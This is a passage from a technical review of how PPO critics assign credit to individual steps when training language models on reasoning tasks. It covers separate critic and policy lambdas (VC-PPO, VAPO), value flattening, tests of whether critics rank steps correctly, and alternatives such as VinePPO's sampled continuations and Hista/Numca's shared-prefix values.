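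*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) tested this in a deliberately easy setting. A 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so any sound method should reach nearly 100%. Training was unstable with λ at 0.99 for both policy and critic. Restricting the critic's predictions to the range from 0 to 1 removed the extreme values and let the training reward approach 1. Training became steadier and faster when the critic's bootstrapped target was also replaced with the plain outcome, while the policy's λ stayed at 0.99.

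*Explained variance* is the share of variation in the target that the critic's predictions account for. In their experiments with bootstrapped targets, it quickly rose almost to 1 while policy training remained unstable, because the critic was matching a target that contained its own earlier predictions. Explained variance is useful for monitoring a critic's accuracy only when it is measured against real outcomes.

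PPO can also collapse for reasons other than bad targets. In the same test, it collapsed even at λ = 1, and a different clipping rule fixed it. Standard clipping at 20% lets a token with probability 0.5 rise to 0.6, but one with probability 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012. The replacement limits the absolute change in probability instead. So the ByteDance diagnosis explains one collapse well but may not explain others.

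### Pretraining the critic and separating the lambdas

Yuan and colleagues named their repaired method Value-Calibrated PPO, or VC-PPO. It starts with *value pretraining*:

1. Freeze the policy after supervised fine-tuning and keep sampling responses from it.
2. Train the critic on the outcomes alone, with λ = 1, until its loss and explained variance level off.
3. Save this critic and begin PPO from it.

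The critic's loss fell in two phases during pretraining. Yuan and colleagues attribute the fast early drop to the critic finding the right range, and think it learns which tokens help in the slower phase. Stopping pretraining too soon reduced accuracy. After 100 steps of PPO, AIME accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They suspect overfitting at 150 steps, although the five-point drop could also be noise. With a pretrained critic, response length no longer collapsed.

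Evidence from elsewhere on pretraining the critic is mixed. Qi and colleagues saw no benefit from warming up the critic on their small problem set. In *CUDA Agent* (2026), which trains a model to write fast GPU code over many turns, leaving out value pretraining gave a critic with low explained variance, and training eventually collapsed. The interactions also became extremely long, so a bad critic doesn't always push length in the same direction. Later methods for agents, such as SAO, also pretrain the critic.

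The second repair uses different values of λ for the critic and the policy. The critic learns at λ = 1, so the final result reaches every prefix at full strength, while the policy's advantages keep a lower λ to reduce noise. Yuan and colleagues argue that noise harms the critic less because regression can average over noisy targets, whereas noise in a policy gradient directly affects the model's behaviour.

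The headline result for VC-PPO is a rise in AIME accuracy from 5.6% to 49.0%, but this compares PPO with an 8,000-token context to VC-PPO with a 16,000-token context. When both use 8,000 tokens, accuracy rises from 5.6% to 41.9%, which is still a very large gain.

| Method (8,000-token context) | Critic's λ | Policy's λ | AIME accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no pretraining | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6 |
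| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 1 | 29.4 |
| GRPO | – | – | 35.8 |

The ablation for separate lambdas probably doesn't measure the harm done by a fading reward in the critic's targets. VC-PPO "without" separate lambdas scored 29.4%, exactly the figure for a policy λ of 1, and the two entries also agree on a second AIME measure and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They appear to be the same run, with both lambdas at 1. If so, the ablation shows only that the policy gained from a λ below 1. Measuring the harm from the critic's targets would take a run with a pretrained critic and both lambdas at 0.95.

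The table also shows that VC-PPO beat GRPO only at policy λ values of 0.95 and 0.99, where the critic's later predictions enter the credit. At a λ of 1, where the critic is only a baseline, VC-PPO did worse than GRPO. At 0.95, the credit for most tokens in a long response depends almost entirely on the pretrained critic's later predictions, so those predictions must have been useful, at least on AIME problems. On GPQA and Codeforces programming problems, VC-PPO and GRPO were within a point of each other at 16,000 tokens.

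### VAPO and the length-adaptive lambda

A fixed λ treats all responses alike even though their lengths vary enormously. A month later, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept both repairs and made the policy's λ depend on the length $l$ of each response. The weights in GAE sum to about 1/(1 − λ), which is roughly how many tokens ahead the credit reaches. Setting it to a fixed fraction α of the response gives

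$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda} = \alpha l \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

They used α = 0.05, a reach of 5% of the response. At 400 tokens this gives the old 0.95, and at 10,000 it gives 0.998. (At 20 tokens or fewer the formula gives zero or less, so λ needs a floor there.)

VAPO combines seven changes to PPO. Its experiments again use Qwen2.5-32B, but without supervised fine-tuning first. The table shows the 2024 AIME score, averaged over 32 attempts per problem, when each change is left out.

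| Component removed | What it does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Value pretraining | Trains the critic for 50 steps before the policy changes | 11 |
| Separate lambdas | Trains the critic at λ = 1 | 33 |
| Length-adaptive λ | Sets the policy's λ from the response length | 45 |
| Higher upper clip | Moves PPO's upper limit from 120% to 128% of the old probability | 46 |
| Token-level loss | Weights all tokens equally, so long responses count for more | 53 |
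| Imitation term | Also trains the model directly to reproduce its correct responses | 54 |
| Group sampling | Uses 512 prompts with 16 responses each, instead of 8,192 prompts with one | 55 |
| None | | 60 |

The full method reached 60.4 within 5,000 updates, compared with 5 for standard PPO and 50 for DAPO, a strong method without a critic. Three repeated runs all peaked between 60 and 61, and none crashed. This is good evidence that the recipe is stable on this model and data, and the spread of about one point suggests that the larger gaps in the table are real. The two repairs from VC-PPO matter most. The results also include the missing ablation, in which removing the separate lambdas lowered the score by 27 points. Yue and colleagues attribute this drop to the fading reward.

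The critic does not account for all of VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO. VAPO took the higher clip and the token-level loss from DAPO but added an imitation term, and without that term its lead shrinks to four points.

In a 10,000-token response, the final reward reaches the first token with a weight of 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹. The length hardly matters, because Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, derive a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at the first token of any long response. At α = 0.05, this is $e^{-20}$, which is also about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

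Under VAPO's length-adaptive rule, the final reward has far more weight at the start of a response than it would with a fixed λ of 0.95, but that weight is still close to zero. It reaches 1% only in the last 23% of the response. Before that, the policy learns almost entirely from changes in the critic's predictions, so the final reward influences early tokens mainly by training the critic. The rule does lengthen the stretch over which the critic's errors can average out.

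### When a wrong critic biases the policy

Relying this heavily on the critic would be safe if its errors did no harm, and Yuan and colleagues offer a proof that an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy gradient. The policy's credit is the target $\hat V_t$ from the earlier formula, now with the policy's λ, minus $V_\phi(s_t)$. They point out that the subtracted term depends only on the state, so it drops out of the expected gradient.

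That much is correct. But $V_\phi$ also appears inside the target, at prefixes that come after the action, and the proof leaves those terms in place. They don't drop out, because the action determines which prefixes come next. Writing $e(s)$ for the critic's error at a prefix, the expected credit is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A_t] = A^\pi(s_t,a_t) - e(s_t) + (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{k}\lambda^{l-1}\,\mathbb{E}[e(s_{t+l})]$$

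The error $e(s_t)$ is harmless, as the proof requires. The errors in the sum vanish at λ = 1. Below 1 they are harmless only if they are equally large whichever action the model takes. (Overrating every continuation by 0.2 doesn't change which one looks best.)

The integer problem shows what happens otherwise. The prefix after the sound first step has a value of 0.9. Suppose that one time in nine the model then forgets zero and the negative numbers, which leaves a value of 0.1, and that otherwise it always succeeds. The critic gets 0.9 right but is fooled by the tidy wrong list, predicting 0.95 after the blunder and 0.85 after the correct step, and it keeps these opinions until the answer. If $w$ is the weight of the final reward, the expected credits are:

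| Reward's weight $w$ | Blunder | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.80 | +0.10 |
| 0.1 | −0.035 | −0.035 |
| 0 | +0.05 | −0.05 |

Training favours the blunder when the weight is below 0.1. With λ = 0.95, the weight is that low whenever the blunder comes more than about 45 tokens before the end. Under VAPO's rule, it is that low whenever the blunder comes before the last 11.5% of the response. More samples don't help, because the error is in the average.

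*Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) makes the same distinction between λ = 1 and lower values. The case for separate lambdas therefore rests on a more modest claim, not on the proof. A critic trained on real outcomes should make smaller errors, so less bias should reach the policy.

Wei and colleagues measured the trade-off directly. They compare the direction of an estimated gradient with that of the true one by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match. For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine is approximately

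$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

where ν measures the noise and $c$ is the cosine for the estimator's average gradient. A larger batch removes the noise, but it can't lift the result above $c$. On HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, they took the gradient over about two million episodes as the truth. Every critic-based estimator they tried had a lower $c$ than GRPO, and usually less noise. With heavy bootstrapping, $c$ also fell further as training went on.

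They measured gradients only in control tasks, but their language-model runs fit the pattern. On mathematics with a three-billion-parameter model, GRPO overtook PPO with α = 0.1 once batches reached 1,024 responses, while PPO with α = 0.5 or 1.5 matched GRPO. VAPO's α of 0.05 means heavier bootstrapping than any of these. Its success at 512 responses per update is consistent with this result, but it's unclear whether the same setting would work with larger batches.

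### How close to 1

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion from VC-PPO. When they trained a 16-billion-parameter model on MATH, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95 but nearly matched it at λ = 1. In ByteDance's VC-PPO experiment, a policy λ of 1 was the worst of the four values tested.

The two results are probably compatible. The DeepSeek comparison describes a single λ, which in standard PPO also sets the critic's target, so raising it to 1 would have fixed the critic. Yuan and colleagues had already fixed theirs and were varying only the policy's λ. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists further successes for ordinary PPO at λ = 1. Training was stable in Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open reproduction of reasoning training, and PPO clearly outperformed GRPO in Logic-RL, although only on logic puzzles. So PPO can work on reasoning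 without VAPO's added techniques, as long as λ isn't left at 0.95.

Fatemi and colleagues object to λ = 1. They argue that the critic's errors then add up in proportion to response length, and that its targets drift outside the range of possible rewards. The first claim is a worst-case bound. At λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel, so the error in a token's credit is the critic's error at that one prefix. The same cancellation makes the target exactly R, so the formula doesn't explain any drift in practice. Noise in the outcomes is a better objection to λ = 1.

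The best λ may lie in a narrow range just below 1 that most experiments skipped. Venkatraman and colleagues compared λ = 1 with λ = 0.999888 on a mixture of short reasoning puzzles. They chose 0.999888 so that the final reward keeps 40% of its weight at the first token of an 8,192-token response. This lower value gave clearly higher rewards, averaged over two runs per setting. They note that earlier comparisons, including DeepSeek's and ByteDance's, went straight from 1 to values at which the reward almost disappears. The table shows how much such small differences in λ matter.

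| Distance from the end | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.998 (VAPO at 10,000 tokens) | λ = 0.999888 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.006 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 tokens | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.14 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 tokens | 2 × 10⁻²²³ | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.33 |

In the small test by Qi and colleagues, the model learned the training problems fastest with a fixed policy λ of 0.99, but its accuracy on the 2025 AIME declined after an early peak. Setting λ to 1 avoided the decline but slowed learning. The best compromise was a length-adaptive λ with α = 0.4, which leaves the first token about 8% of the reward's weight. None of these studies establishes the best λ for the policy, which should depend on how good the critic is. Researchers agree more on the critic's target. VC-PPO, VAPO, Qi and colleagues, and Venkatraman and colleagues all use the plain outcome (λ = 1), though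 Fatemi and colleagues object to λ = 1 for the critic as well.

### What a better lambda can't repair

Two theoretical papers with the same title, neither containing experiments, question how far VAPO's approach can go. In *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO*, Shao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) call the length-adaptive formula a heuristic whose form has not been proved best. They also warn that results may be sensitive to α and that seven interacting changes are hard to analyse. The later experiments support the concern about α. VAPO's ablations remove one component at a time, so they can't show how the components interact. The losses in the table add up to well over the 55-point gap between VAPO and standard PPO, so the components must overlap or depend on one another.

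In their follow-up, Shao and Cheng (2025) wrongly expect VAPO's credit to approach the plain outcome on long responses because λ approaches 1. But the number of tokens grows as fast as λ's distance from 1 shrinks, so the first token's share of the reward stays at two in a billion. Correcting this strengthens their main argument, that the credit can only be as good as the differences between the critic's predictions. For an early step in a long response, those differences may be tiny and noisy. Neural networks also tend to learn smooth functions, so a critic may blur the sudden drop in value where one false line ruins a solution.

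Guo, Yang and colleagues doubt that a critic can do much better. They argue that a model reasoning at length often revises what it wrote earlier, so the final reward is hard to predict from a partial response. Values are still meaningful in this case because they already account for later corrections. But revision makes individual outcomes a noisier guide to the values of early prefixes, and a critic trained on those outcomes may learn only to predict how hard the problem is. Consistent with this, *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) found that PPO critics' predictions change comparatively little within responses where the measured values change sharply.

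## Whether critics can tell good steps from bad ones

The third assumption was that learned values separate good steps from bad ones. A critic that tracks only a problem's difficulty can still look accurate, so tests must measure how its predictions change along a response. Researchers compare those predictions with Monte Carlo values from the same policy. These values are somewhat noisy, but with 100 or more continuations per prefix they are far more precise than a single outcome. Several groups have run such tests since 2024, and their results largely agree.

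### Ranking problems and ranking steps

Kazemnejad and colleagues ran an early test in 2024, when they introduced VinePPO. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH using PPO with λ = 1 and responses of up to 1,024 tokens. For reference, they estimated the value after each reasoning step from 256 continuations. The critic was inaccurate at first, and by the end of training 65% of its predictions were within 0.05 of the reference. Estimates from nine fresh continuations per state were that close 70% to 90% of the time throughout training.

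These percentages make both methods look more accurate than they are. Nine continuations cannot give an estimate within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5, because the nearest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9. Most states must therefore have had values close to 0 or 1, which are easier to estimate. Even so, the critic often gave high values to states from which the policy almost never succeeded, and low values to states from which it almost always succeeded.

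In a second test, the critic only had to rank steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same state and checked whether the critic gave its highest prediction to the step with the highest measured value. The critic's accuracy stayed near the 20% expected from random guessing for most of training and improved only slightly. Estimating each step's value from nine sampled continuations identified the best step with high accuracy, so the differences between steps were large enough to detect with modest sampling.

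This critic was well trained, though, by the usual measure, explained variance. Kazemnejad and colleagues calculated this against the sampled values and got between 0.7 and 0.9.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a policy succeeds 80% of the time on half of its problems and 20% of the time on the other half. Within each response, the value is 0.1 above the problem's average at half of the prefixes and 0.1 below it at the rest. The variance between problems is 0.3² = 0.09, and the variance within responses is 0.1² = 0.01. A critic that predicts the problem's average at every prefix has an explained variance of 0.09/0.10 = 0.9, but it can't rank two possible next steps because it gives them the same value.

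The gap is even harder to see when a developer measures explained variance against actual rewards. Right-or-wrong rewards in this example have a variance of 0.25, so a perfect critic would score 0.10/0.25 = 0.40 and the flat critic would score 0.36. A developer who saw 0.36 in a training log would have little reason to suspect that the critic was missing all the step-level information.

Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that the critic's error grew along the response, while the error of the nine-sample estimates shrank. They suggest that early steps resemble the training data, which lets the critic rely on memorization, whereas later steps are more varied. Their experiments with sampling temperature fit this explanation. Raising the temperature makes responses more varied, and VinePPO learned faster at higher temperatures, but PPO didn't benefit and diverged at 1.0.

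A critic that had learned only how hard the problem is would also produce an error that grows over the course of a solution, even without memorization. In the integer problem from the first section, a constant prediction of 0.5 is correct at the prompt. It is off by 0.4 after each of the first two steps and by 0.5 after the last, because the true value moves away from 0.5.

The mistakes a critic needs to detect can be subtle. One MATH problem gives f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x, and asks for g(4). Kazemnejad and colleagues show a response in which the model proposes to find f(x) when x = 4. It should have looked for the x at which f(x) = 4. The proposal is fluent and looks reasonable, but VinePPO's estimate of the chance of success falls by 0.6.

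### How much a critic adds to a group average

If a critic mostly captures how difficult a problem is, it should do about as well as the average reward of several responses to that problem, which is the baseline GRPO uses. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built the State Value Estimation Benchmark to make this comparison. For the main test, they collected about 5,000 prefixes from Qwen2.5-1.5B's responses to roughly 1,000 mathematics problems. They kept only problems that the model solved between 10% and 80% of the time, and estimated each prefix's value from 20 continuations. The policy stayed frozen while the critic trained on stored responses.

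| Estimate of a prefix's value | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Average reward of 40 responses to the problem | 0.164 |
| Critic on unseen data, λ = 0.95 | 0.169 |
| Critic on unseen data, λ = 1 | 0.161 |
| Critic on data it was trained on, λ = 0.95 | 0.158 |
| Critic on data it was trained on, λ = 1 | 0.152 |

The critic is not meaningfully better than the group average on unseen data. Chen and colleagues also plotted the difference between the critic's estimate and the group average at each prefix and found that it clustered tightly around zero. They conclude that PPO's critic collapses to the group average, so PPO has much the same information as GRPO.

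The critic still needs some skill to match that average, because on unseen data it has to judge difficulty from the text, whereas the average comes from 40 actual results on the problem. The benchmark's reference values are also fairly rough. Each uses 20 continuations, which leaves a standard error of up to 0.11, so no method could reach an error of zero. But if the critic had learned much about steps, its estimates at individual prefixes would probably differ more from the average.

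The critic's lower error on familiar data, 0.152, may not reflect an ability to judge steps either. Its training data included the outcome of each of these responses. Prefixes of successful responses tend to have higher values than prefixes of failed ones, so memorizing the outcomes would be enough to reduce the error.

Chen and colleagues repeated the test with a three-billion-parameter policy on five types of problem, including science questions and programming. Even on its own training data, the critic improved on the group average by only 0.013 to 0.021. On every type, the critic's estimate was more accurate than a single fresh continuation from the prefix but less accurate than the average of two.

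### The direction of change

A critic's average error combines mistakes about problems with mistakes about steps. Wang and colleagues isolated the mistakes about steps in *TPPO* by checking only whether the critic's prediction moved in the right direction. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with PPO. At each of five checkpoints, the policy wrote eight responses to each of 64 training problems. The researchers then measured the value at nine points in each response, from 10% to 90% of its length, using 128 continuations per point. This gave 4,096 intervals per checkpoint over which the value could rise or fall.

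The critic's prediction moved in the same direction as the measured value in 50.34% of cases at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last. Further training on more outcomes did not improve this agreement and apparently reduced it slightly.

The drop below 50% is hard to interpret because 50% is only roughly the chance level. True values can't drift up or down on average, but they can make many small rises and a few large falls. A critic whose predictions always rise, or always fall, could therefore score above or below 50% without distinguishing any steps. The set of scored intervals also changed during training. The measure excludes intervals with no measured change, whose share grew from about a third to about half, presumably because the policy always succeeded or always failed from more of the prefixes. The safest reading is that the critic began near chance and never rose above it.

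Noise in the measured values pulls any critic's score towards 50%, but it probably doesn't explain the whole result. In a separate comparison with a frozen policy, Wang and colleagues kept only the changes larger than one standard error. A standard critic was then right 51.19% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 49.57% to 52.69%.

These errors affect credit. At λ = 1, each token's credit is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that token. If the value rises between two points, the earlier one should receive more credit, but a critic that predicts a fall gives it less. Such errors leave the expected gradient correct, as earlier sections explained, but *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* shows that they don't cancel exactly in a finite batch, so they add noise to the update. When PPO reuses a batch for several updates, the errors can also change which tokens it clips.

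The same paper reported the finding, described earlier, that critics' predictions change little within a response, which it calls *value flattening*. Its main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base, with 64 responses, 19 intermediate points in each and 128 to 256 continuations per point. The critic's predictions barely changed between nearly all neighbouring points, even where the measured values changed sharply.

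Training made the flattening worse, reducing the share of the critic's variation that occurred within responses. The paper also averaged the critic's predictions over each response and found that these averages got better at separating right answers from wrong ones during training. A developer who tracked only this separation would have thought the critic was improving.

When a critic's predictions do change, they may change only after the step responsible. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined whether a PPO critic could measure confidence in individual claims. In its examples, the critic's value didn't fall at the step containing an error that later led to a contradiction. It rose when the response verified a conclusion, but not at the earlier steps that made the conclusion possible. The paper describes the critic as "a semantic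 classifier rather than an uncertainty verifier".

It attributes this to the training target, which is based on the final answer and not on whether the current step is correct. That explains why a critic's value may not fall after an error that the policy would later fix, but not why it stays high after an error that ruins the solution, since the chance of a correct final answer has also fallen. In the integer problem, a perfect critic's value falls from 0.9 to 0.1 as soon as the model omits the negative numbers, long before anything contradicts the list.

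*S3AC* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. In a response by a 35-billion-parameter model, the critic's value rises when the text identifies candidate values and again when it determines the requested term, 4/5. The critic's predictions clearly vary over the response, and larger critics may well capture more of what happens within a response. But a critic that responded only to the appearance of a plausible answer would behave the same way, so the example is weak evidence that this critic can separate good steps from bad ones. A stronger test would compare its values on this response with its values on one that reaches a wrong answer just as smoothly.

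### Whether the loss itself favours flat predictions

*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* offers a mathematical reason for flattening. With λ = 1 and a reward only at the end, every prefix in a response has the same target, $R$. Let $v_t$ be the critic's prediction at prefix $t$, and let $\bar v$ be the average of its $T$ predictions in the response. Each error then has two parts:

$$v_t - R = (\bar v - R) + (v_t - \bar v)$$

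Squaring this and averaging over the response produces a cross term, which vanishes because deviations from an average add up to zero. What remains is

$$\text{loss on the response} = (\bar v - R)^2 + \text{Var}(v_1, \dots, v_T)$$

The first term measures how far the average prediction is from the outcome. The second is the variance of the predictions within the response, and it adds to the loss whether or not the variation is accurate. The paper calls it an implicit variance penalty.

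The failed solution to the integer problem illustrates the penalty. The true value is 0.5 at the prompt, 0.9 after the first step and 0.1 after the second, and the outcome is 0.

| Critic's predictions | Mean term | Variance term | Loss on this response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.9, 0.1 (perfect) | 0.25 | 0.107 | 0.357 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 (flat) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Judged on this response alone, the perfect critic does worse than the flat one, and the variance term accounts for the whole difference.

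Squared error doesn't favour flat predictions in general, because the prediction that minimises it is the average outcome over many responses, as the first section explained. Wang and colleagues derive this by differentiating the loss. Nine in ten continuations from the sound first step succeed, so the perfect critic's average loss at that prefix is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, while the flat critic's is 0.25. With unlimited data from a fixed policy, and a network able to represent the values, training on squared error would recover every rise and fall in those values.

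The variance penalty therefore does apply within each response, but other responses that share the same prefix more than offset it. When accurate predictions vary, the mean term falls on average by more than the variance term rises. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* notes that a shared target doesn't make the true values equal, and presents the penalty as only one contributing factor. Flattening can persist only if something prevents the evidence from other responses from correcting it.

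### Limited data, similar gradients and limited networks

Experiments with frozen policies make it unlikely that the changing policy is the main cause of critics' poor performance, even though each update shifts the values a critic must learn. Chen and colleagues' critic stayed close to the group average although its policy never changed. In Wang and colleagues' comparison with a frozen policy, a standard critic correctly predicted the direction of change in 50.51% of all intervals with a measured change.

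They also replaced squared error with cross-entropy, a loss designed for predicting probabilities, and got 50.70%, so switching between the two standard losses isn't enough. The loss could still be at fault, because cross-entropy also favours flat predictions within a single response when the average prediction is held fixed.

Limited data is a more convincing explanation. Venkatraman and colleagues note that the final outcome can be a very noisy sample of a prefix's value, and a long prefix rarely occurs often enough to average out the noise. In the flattening experiments, each batch contained eight responses to each of 64 problems. All eight outcomes are evidence about how hard the problem is, but often only one is evidence about a particular step late in a response. The critic therefore has far more data about a problem's difficulty than about any single step.

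Limited data can flatten predictions in two ways. A critic that learns only the difficulty of each problem will predict the same average at every prefix. A critic that memorizes its training responses will predict close to 1 throughout a successful response and close to 0 throughout a failed one, because that minimizes the loss on those responses. A critic can learn to predict rises and falls accurately only by pooling similar steps across responses.

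The way networks learn makes this harder. Neighbouring prefixes differ by one token, and the critic represents them internally in almost the same way. In the simplest case, the critic's last layer multiplies an internal representation $h_t$ by a vector of weights $w$ to produce its prediction. The gradient of the squared error with respect to those weights is

$$2(v_t - R)\,h_t$$

If two prefixes have nearly the same $h_t$ and errors of the same sign, their gradients point in nearly the same direction. The thousands of tokens in a response then act more like a few training examples repeated many times. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* found that gradients within a response were well aligned throughout training, though less so for tokens that were farther apart. It also found that the critic's representations used a median of only about 4.3 independent directions within a response.

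Similar gradients across prefixes help the network correct an error in its average prediction, because it can move all its predictions together. A sudden drop in value is harder to learn because the network has to move the predictions for some prefixes relative to others, and the part of the gradient that all prefixes share then cancels, leaving only the small differences between them.

The alignment of gradients is correlated with the flattening, but this doesn't prove that the gradients cause it. The repairs proposed in the same papers provide better evidence. They change where the critic's loss applies or how its output is built, and they make its step-level predictions somewhat more accurate without new labels or continuations. This suggests that the outcomes contained at least some of the information and that ordinary training failed to extract it.

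The flattening paper also looked for the effect outside language. FrozenLake is a small game in which a program crosses a grid of slippery ice from a start to a goal while avoiding holes. The program receives 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so each square's value is the probability of reaching the goal from there. As the researchers enlarged the grid while keeping the training settings fixed, the critic's predictions differed less between neighbouring squares and agreed less with the true values.

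Flattening occurs in FrozenLake, which has no text and where different routes can reach the same square, so it doesn't require text or ever-growing histories. This fits the limited-data explanation, because the same amount of training has to cover more squares in a larger maze. But most squares in a larger maze are also further from the goal, and success is probably rarer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of states from the effect of distance to the reward.

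Shan and colleagues favour a rival explanation, which is that a single pass through the network may not be enough to compute the true values, however good the training. They draw on a theoretical result about a family of decision processes in which computing the value is *P-complete*. Such problems can be solved in a reasonable number of steps, but computer scientists believe that not all of them can be solved in a small, fixed number of parallel stages, which is roughly what one pass through a network provides.

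The theorem shows that such processes exist, but not that competition mathematics is one of them. Still, the argument is plausible for some prefixes. To predict whether a half-finished proof will succeed, a critic may have to compute where it leads, and the policy itself would need thousands of tokens to do that. The improvements from changed training show that ordinary critics haven't yet reached any such limit, but they don't show how much training alone can improve critics.

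### Decisions far from the outcome

In the mathematics experiments, the model writes one continuous text. Language models also work as agents that issue commands, receive replies and may act many times before they get feedback on whether the task succeeded. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested ordinary PPO critics on two such agent tasks. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a product that matches a description.

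Liu and colleagues stopped at various points in an episode, sampled several next actions and continued from each several times. They then checked whether the critic ranked pairs of actions in the same order as the measured results. To see whether distance from the end of the episode mattered, they divided the starting points into thirds by the number of steps remaining.

On both tasks, the critic ranked actions less accurately the further they were from the end, and its accuracy approached the random baseline in the most distant third. Explained variance also fell with distance, but Liu and colleagues found that a critic could still partly predict returns while failing to identify the better action. The critic ranked early actions poorly even though it scored each action from the state after the environment had replied, an advantage critics don't have in mathematics.

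At first sight this conflicts with VinePPO, where the critic's error was smallest at the start of a response. The two studies measured different things. Early in a mathematical response, the true value is usually still close to the problem's average, so a critic can have a small error without distinguishing between steps at all. Liu and colleagues' ranking test removes that advantage, because all the actions it compares start from the same point in the same task. (Early actions may also differ less in their true effects, which would make them harder for any method to rank.)

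On these tasks, the critics' ranking of actions improved overall during training, but unsteadily, and their loss fell at first before rising again and fluctuating. This is still a better trend than in Wang and colleagues' mathematics experiment, where the critic never got better at telling good steps from bad ones. The difference may arise because the environment's replies give direct evidence of progress, such as a message confirming that the agent has picked up the right object, while a line of algebra comes with no such confirmation.

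## Changes to the critic meant to restore credit for single steps

Tests of ordinary critics suggest several possible reasons they fail to credit single steps: too few outcomes for each prefix, a loss that favours flat predictions within a response, nearly identical gradients at neighbouring tokens, and too little computation in a single pass. Researchers have proposed at least one fix for each. Most of their papers report both how well the new critic tracks measured values and how much the trained model improves, and the two don't always rise together.

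### More continuations from each state

In VinePPO, Kazemnejad and colleagues treat the shortage of outcomes as the whole problem and collect more of them. They cut each training response at its reasoning steps, estimate the value at each cut from nine Monte Carlo continuations, and credit each step with the change in value. Every token in a step gets the same credit. They train the policy on the original responses and use the continuations only to estimate values.

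This method is PPO at λ = 0 with sampled values in place of a critic's predictions, so the credit is correct on average with any number of continuations. With $K$ continuations per state, the variance of the credit is roughly $2p(1-p)/K$ where the value is about $p$ and changes little. With a perfect critic at λ = 1, the credit is the outcome minus the critic's prediction, which has a variance of $p(1-p)$. One continuation per state therefore gives about twice the variance of a perfect critic at λ = 1, while nine give less than a quarter of it. When Kazemnejad and colleagues tried 1, 3 and 9 continuations on a 1.1-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose with each increase, although even small numbers worked well.

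The VinePPO experiments used GSM8K and MATH to train two models from 2024, DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B. PPO was tuned extensively and VinePPO used the same settings, so the two methods differed only in how they estimated values. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy with both models on both datasets. Its iterations took up to five times as long as PPO's with RhoMath and up to twice as long with DeepSeekMath. It still reached PPO's best accuracy sooner because it needed fewer steps. With RhoMath it took 9 times fewer steps and a third of the time, and with DeepSeekMath it took 2.8 times fewer steps and about two thirds of the time.

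The VinePPO experiments are among the clearest evidence that better credit for steps improves a model. VinePPO also beat GRPO, which has no critic, so removing a bad critic can't be the only reason for its success. At any given accuracy on the training problems, VinePPO had higher test accuracy than the other methods.

Sampling continuations is harder to apply to long responses, because the amount of text to sample grows with the square of the response's length. A longer response has more prefixes, and each continuation is longer too. The responses here had at most 1,024 tokens. If segments have $L$ tokens, each prefix gets $K$ continuations, and continuations are about as long as the rest of the original response, a response of $T$ tokens needs about $KT/2L$ times its own length in extra text. With nine continuations and 120-token segments, that is 38 times for a 1,000-token response and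 860 times for a 23,000-token one. Shan and colleagues estimate that even with only four continuations per prefix, VinePPO would need 4.3 times as much computation per iteration as PPO at an average of 2,048 tokens.

### Outcomes borrowed from other responses

GRPO already samples a group of responses to each problem. The outcome of one response could help evaluate the others if there were a way to tell which prefixes are alike. Two responses almost never share a long prefix, so Chen and colleagues loosen the definition of a state.

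Their first method, Numca, reduces each prefix to the set of numbers it mentions. The value of that set is the average final reward of all responses that pass through it. In the integer problem, every response that had found −4 and 4 would share one value, and those that then listed only 1, 2 and 3 would share a lower one. Numca keeps these values in a lookup table, which adds almost no computation.

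On the number-heavy part of Chen and colleagues' benchmark, Numca had a mean error of 0.136, compared with 0.164 for the group average. That part suits the method because it includes only problems whose solutions introduce more than four new numbers. On science questions, Numca was no better than the group average (0.217 against 0.215).

Their second method, Hista, replaces the numbers with the language model's own internal representations. It compresses each response into a short sequence of vectors and measures the distance $d_i$ from a prefix to the other prefixes for the same problem. The value is then an average over the $k$ nearest ones, with closer prefixes counting for more:

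$$\hat V(s) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i / d_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} 1/d_i}$$

Across five types of problem, Hista's error ranged from 0.119 to 0.173, while the group average's error ranged from 0.157 to 0.215. Hista is about as accurate as averaging two new continuations from every prefix, but it generates no extra text.

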